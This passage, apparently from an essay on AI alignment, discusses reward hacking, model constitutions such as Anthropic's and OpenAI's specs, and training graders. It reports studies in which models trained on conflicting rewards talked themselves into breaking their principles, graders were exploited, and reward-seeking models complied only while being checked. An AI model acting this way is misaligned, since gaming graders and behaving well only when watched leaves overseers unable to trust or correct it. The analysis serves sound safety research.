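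The same pressure can affect a model's reasoning even if nobody scores it. Suppose a model sometimes persuades itself that a rule doesn't apply, then breaks the rule and earns a high reward. The training update strengthens everything that led up to the reward, including the bad argument. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found this pattern in models that had been given written principles and then trained on rewards that conflicted with those principles. As training went on, the models' reasoning contained more justifications for behaviour that the principles ruled out. Another language model rated how genuine the reasoning was, so the measurements include that model's errors.

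Like the theorem about hackable rewards, an incentive analysis can show which behaviour would earn more reward, but not whether training will produce it. The experiments on o3 suggest that training sometimes produces such behaviour, though the replication on Olmo 3 suggests that this doesn't always happen. The analysis also depends on a conflict between the rules and the reward. When an agent can follow a rule without losing reward, it gains nothing by breaking the rule, and even a weak monitor is enough to deter violations.

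### Values written as documents

Some developers now state their models' values in ordinary language. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec both describe how a model should behave and which considerations should prevail when they conflict. Such documents depend on the ability that impressed Barnett. For example, an instruction to leave the house clean covers the kitchen without mentioning it, because the reader knows what a clean house is.

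A prose document can also leave a hard choice open. In the would-be emigrant's case, it can instruct the model to explain the choice and let her decide. Whose values the document should state is still a political question that better prose won't settle.

Conflicts between principles are a harder problem. Twenty principles form 190 pairs, and any pair may conflict in some situation. The experiment with the contradictory tests shows that one sentence about priority can help a great deal when its writer knows where the conflict lies. For conflicts that nobody foresaw, the people writing the principles could rank them all, but a model that took a strict ranking literally would behave absurdly. If honesty always outranked kindness, for example, the model could never be even slightly imprecise to be kind. The writers therefore have to rely on the model to weigh the principles sensibly, and a model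 under pressure from a reward may weigh them in whatever way lets it finish the task.

The theorems about reward hacking don't strictly apply to a document such as a constitution, because they compare reward functions and a document assigns no numbers. If a model read its constitution and acted on it, there would be no proxy to exploit. But developers have to get the model to act on it, and an obvious way is to have a grader score each reply for compliance and train on the scores. Those scores are a proxy reward, so they are almost certainly hackable, however good the document is. For example, if the grader tends to mistake a confident tone for honesty, training will make the model sound confident.

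A grader that has read a good document may still be a better proxy than most. Unlike a unit test, it can judge situations the document doesn't cover, so large omissions should be rarer. But rare errors remain dangerous under heavy optimisation, as in the table of plans above.

Developers can also teach a model a document by training it to predict text about that document, without scoring its compliance. Højmark and colleagues' experiment accidentally tested this approach, and their invented documents changed behaviour a great deal without any grader. Both sets of documents made the early model break promises much less often, possibly because they kept mentioning honesty. But a description of the developers' values influenced the late model less than a description of its reward did. Training on a constitution may work much better before heavy reinforcement learning than after it, or when later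 rewards don't contradict the text, but this experiment can't show whether either is true.

Developers could instead keep the constitution out of the reward and use it to judge the finished model, as Skalse and colleagues recommended for learned rewards. Training then cannot reward the model for exploiting the judge's mistakes. This works well for a model like the circling boat, which behaves the same way whoever is watching, but less well for a reward-seeker, which may follow the constitution during the check because it expects a good score for doing so. Højmark and colleagues point out that correcting such a model when it misbehaves may only teach it more about what graders reward. They cite earlier work in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. They therefore recommend measuring reward-seeking during training, when developers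 can still change the rewards that produce it.
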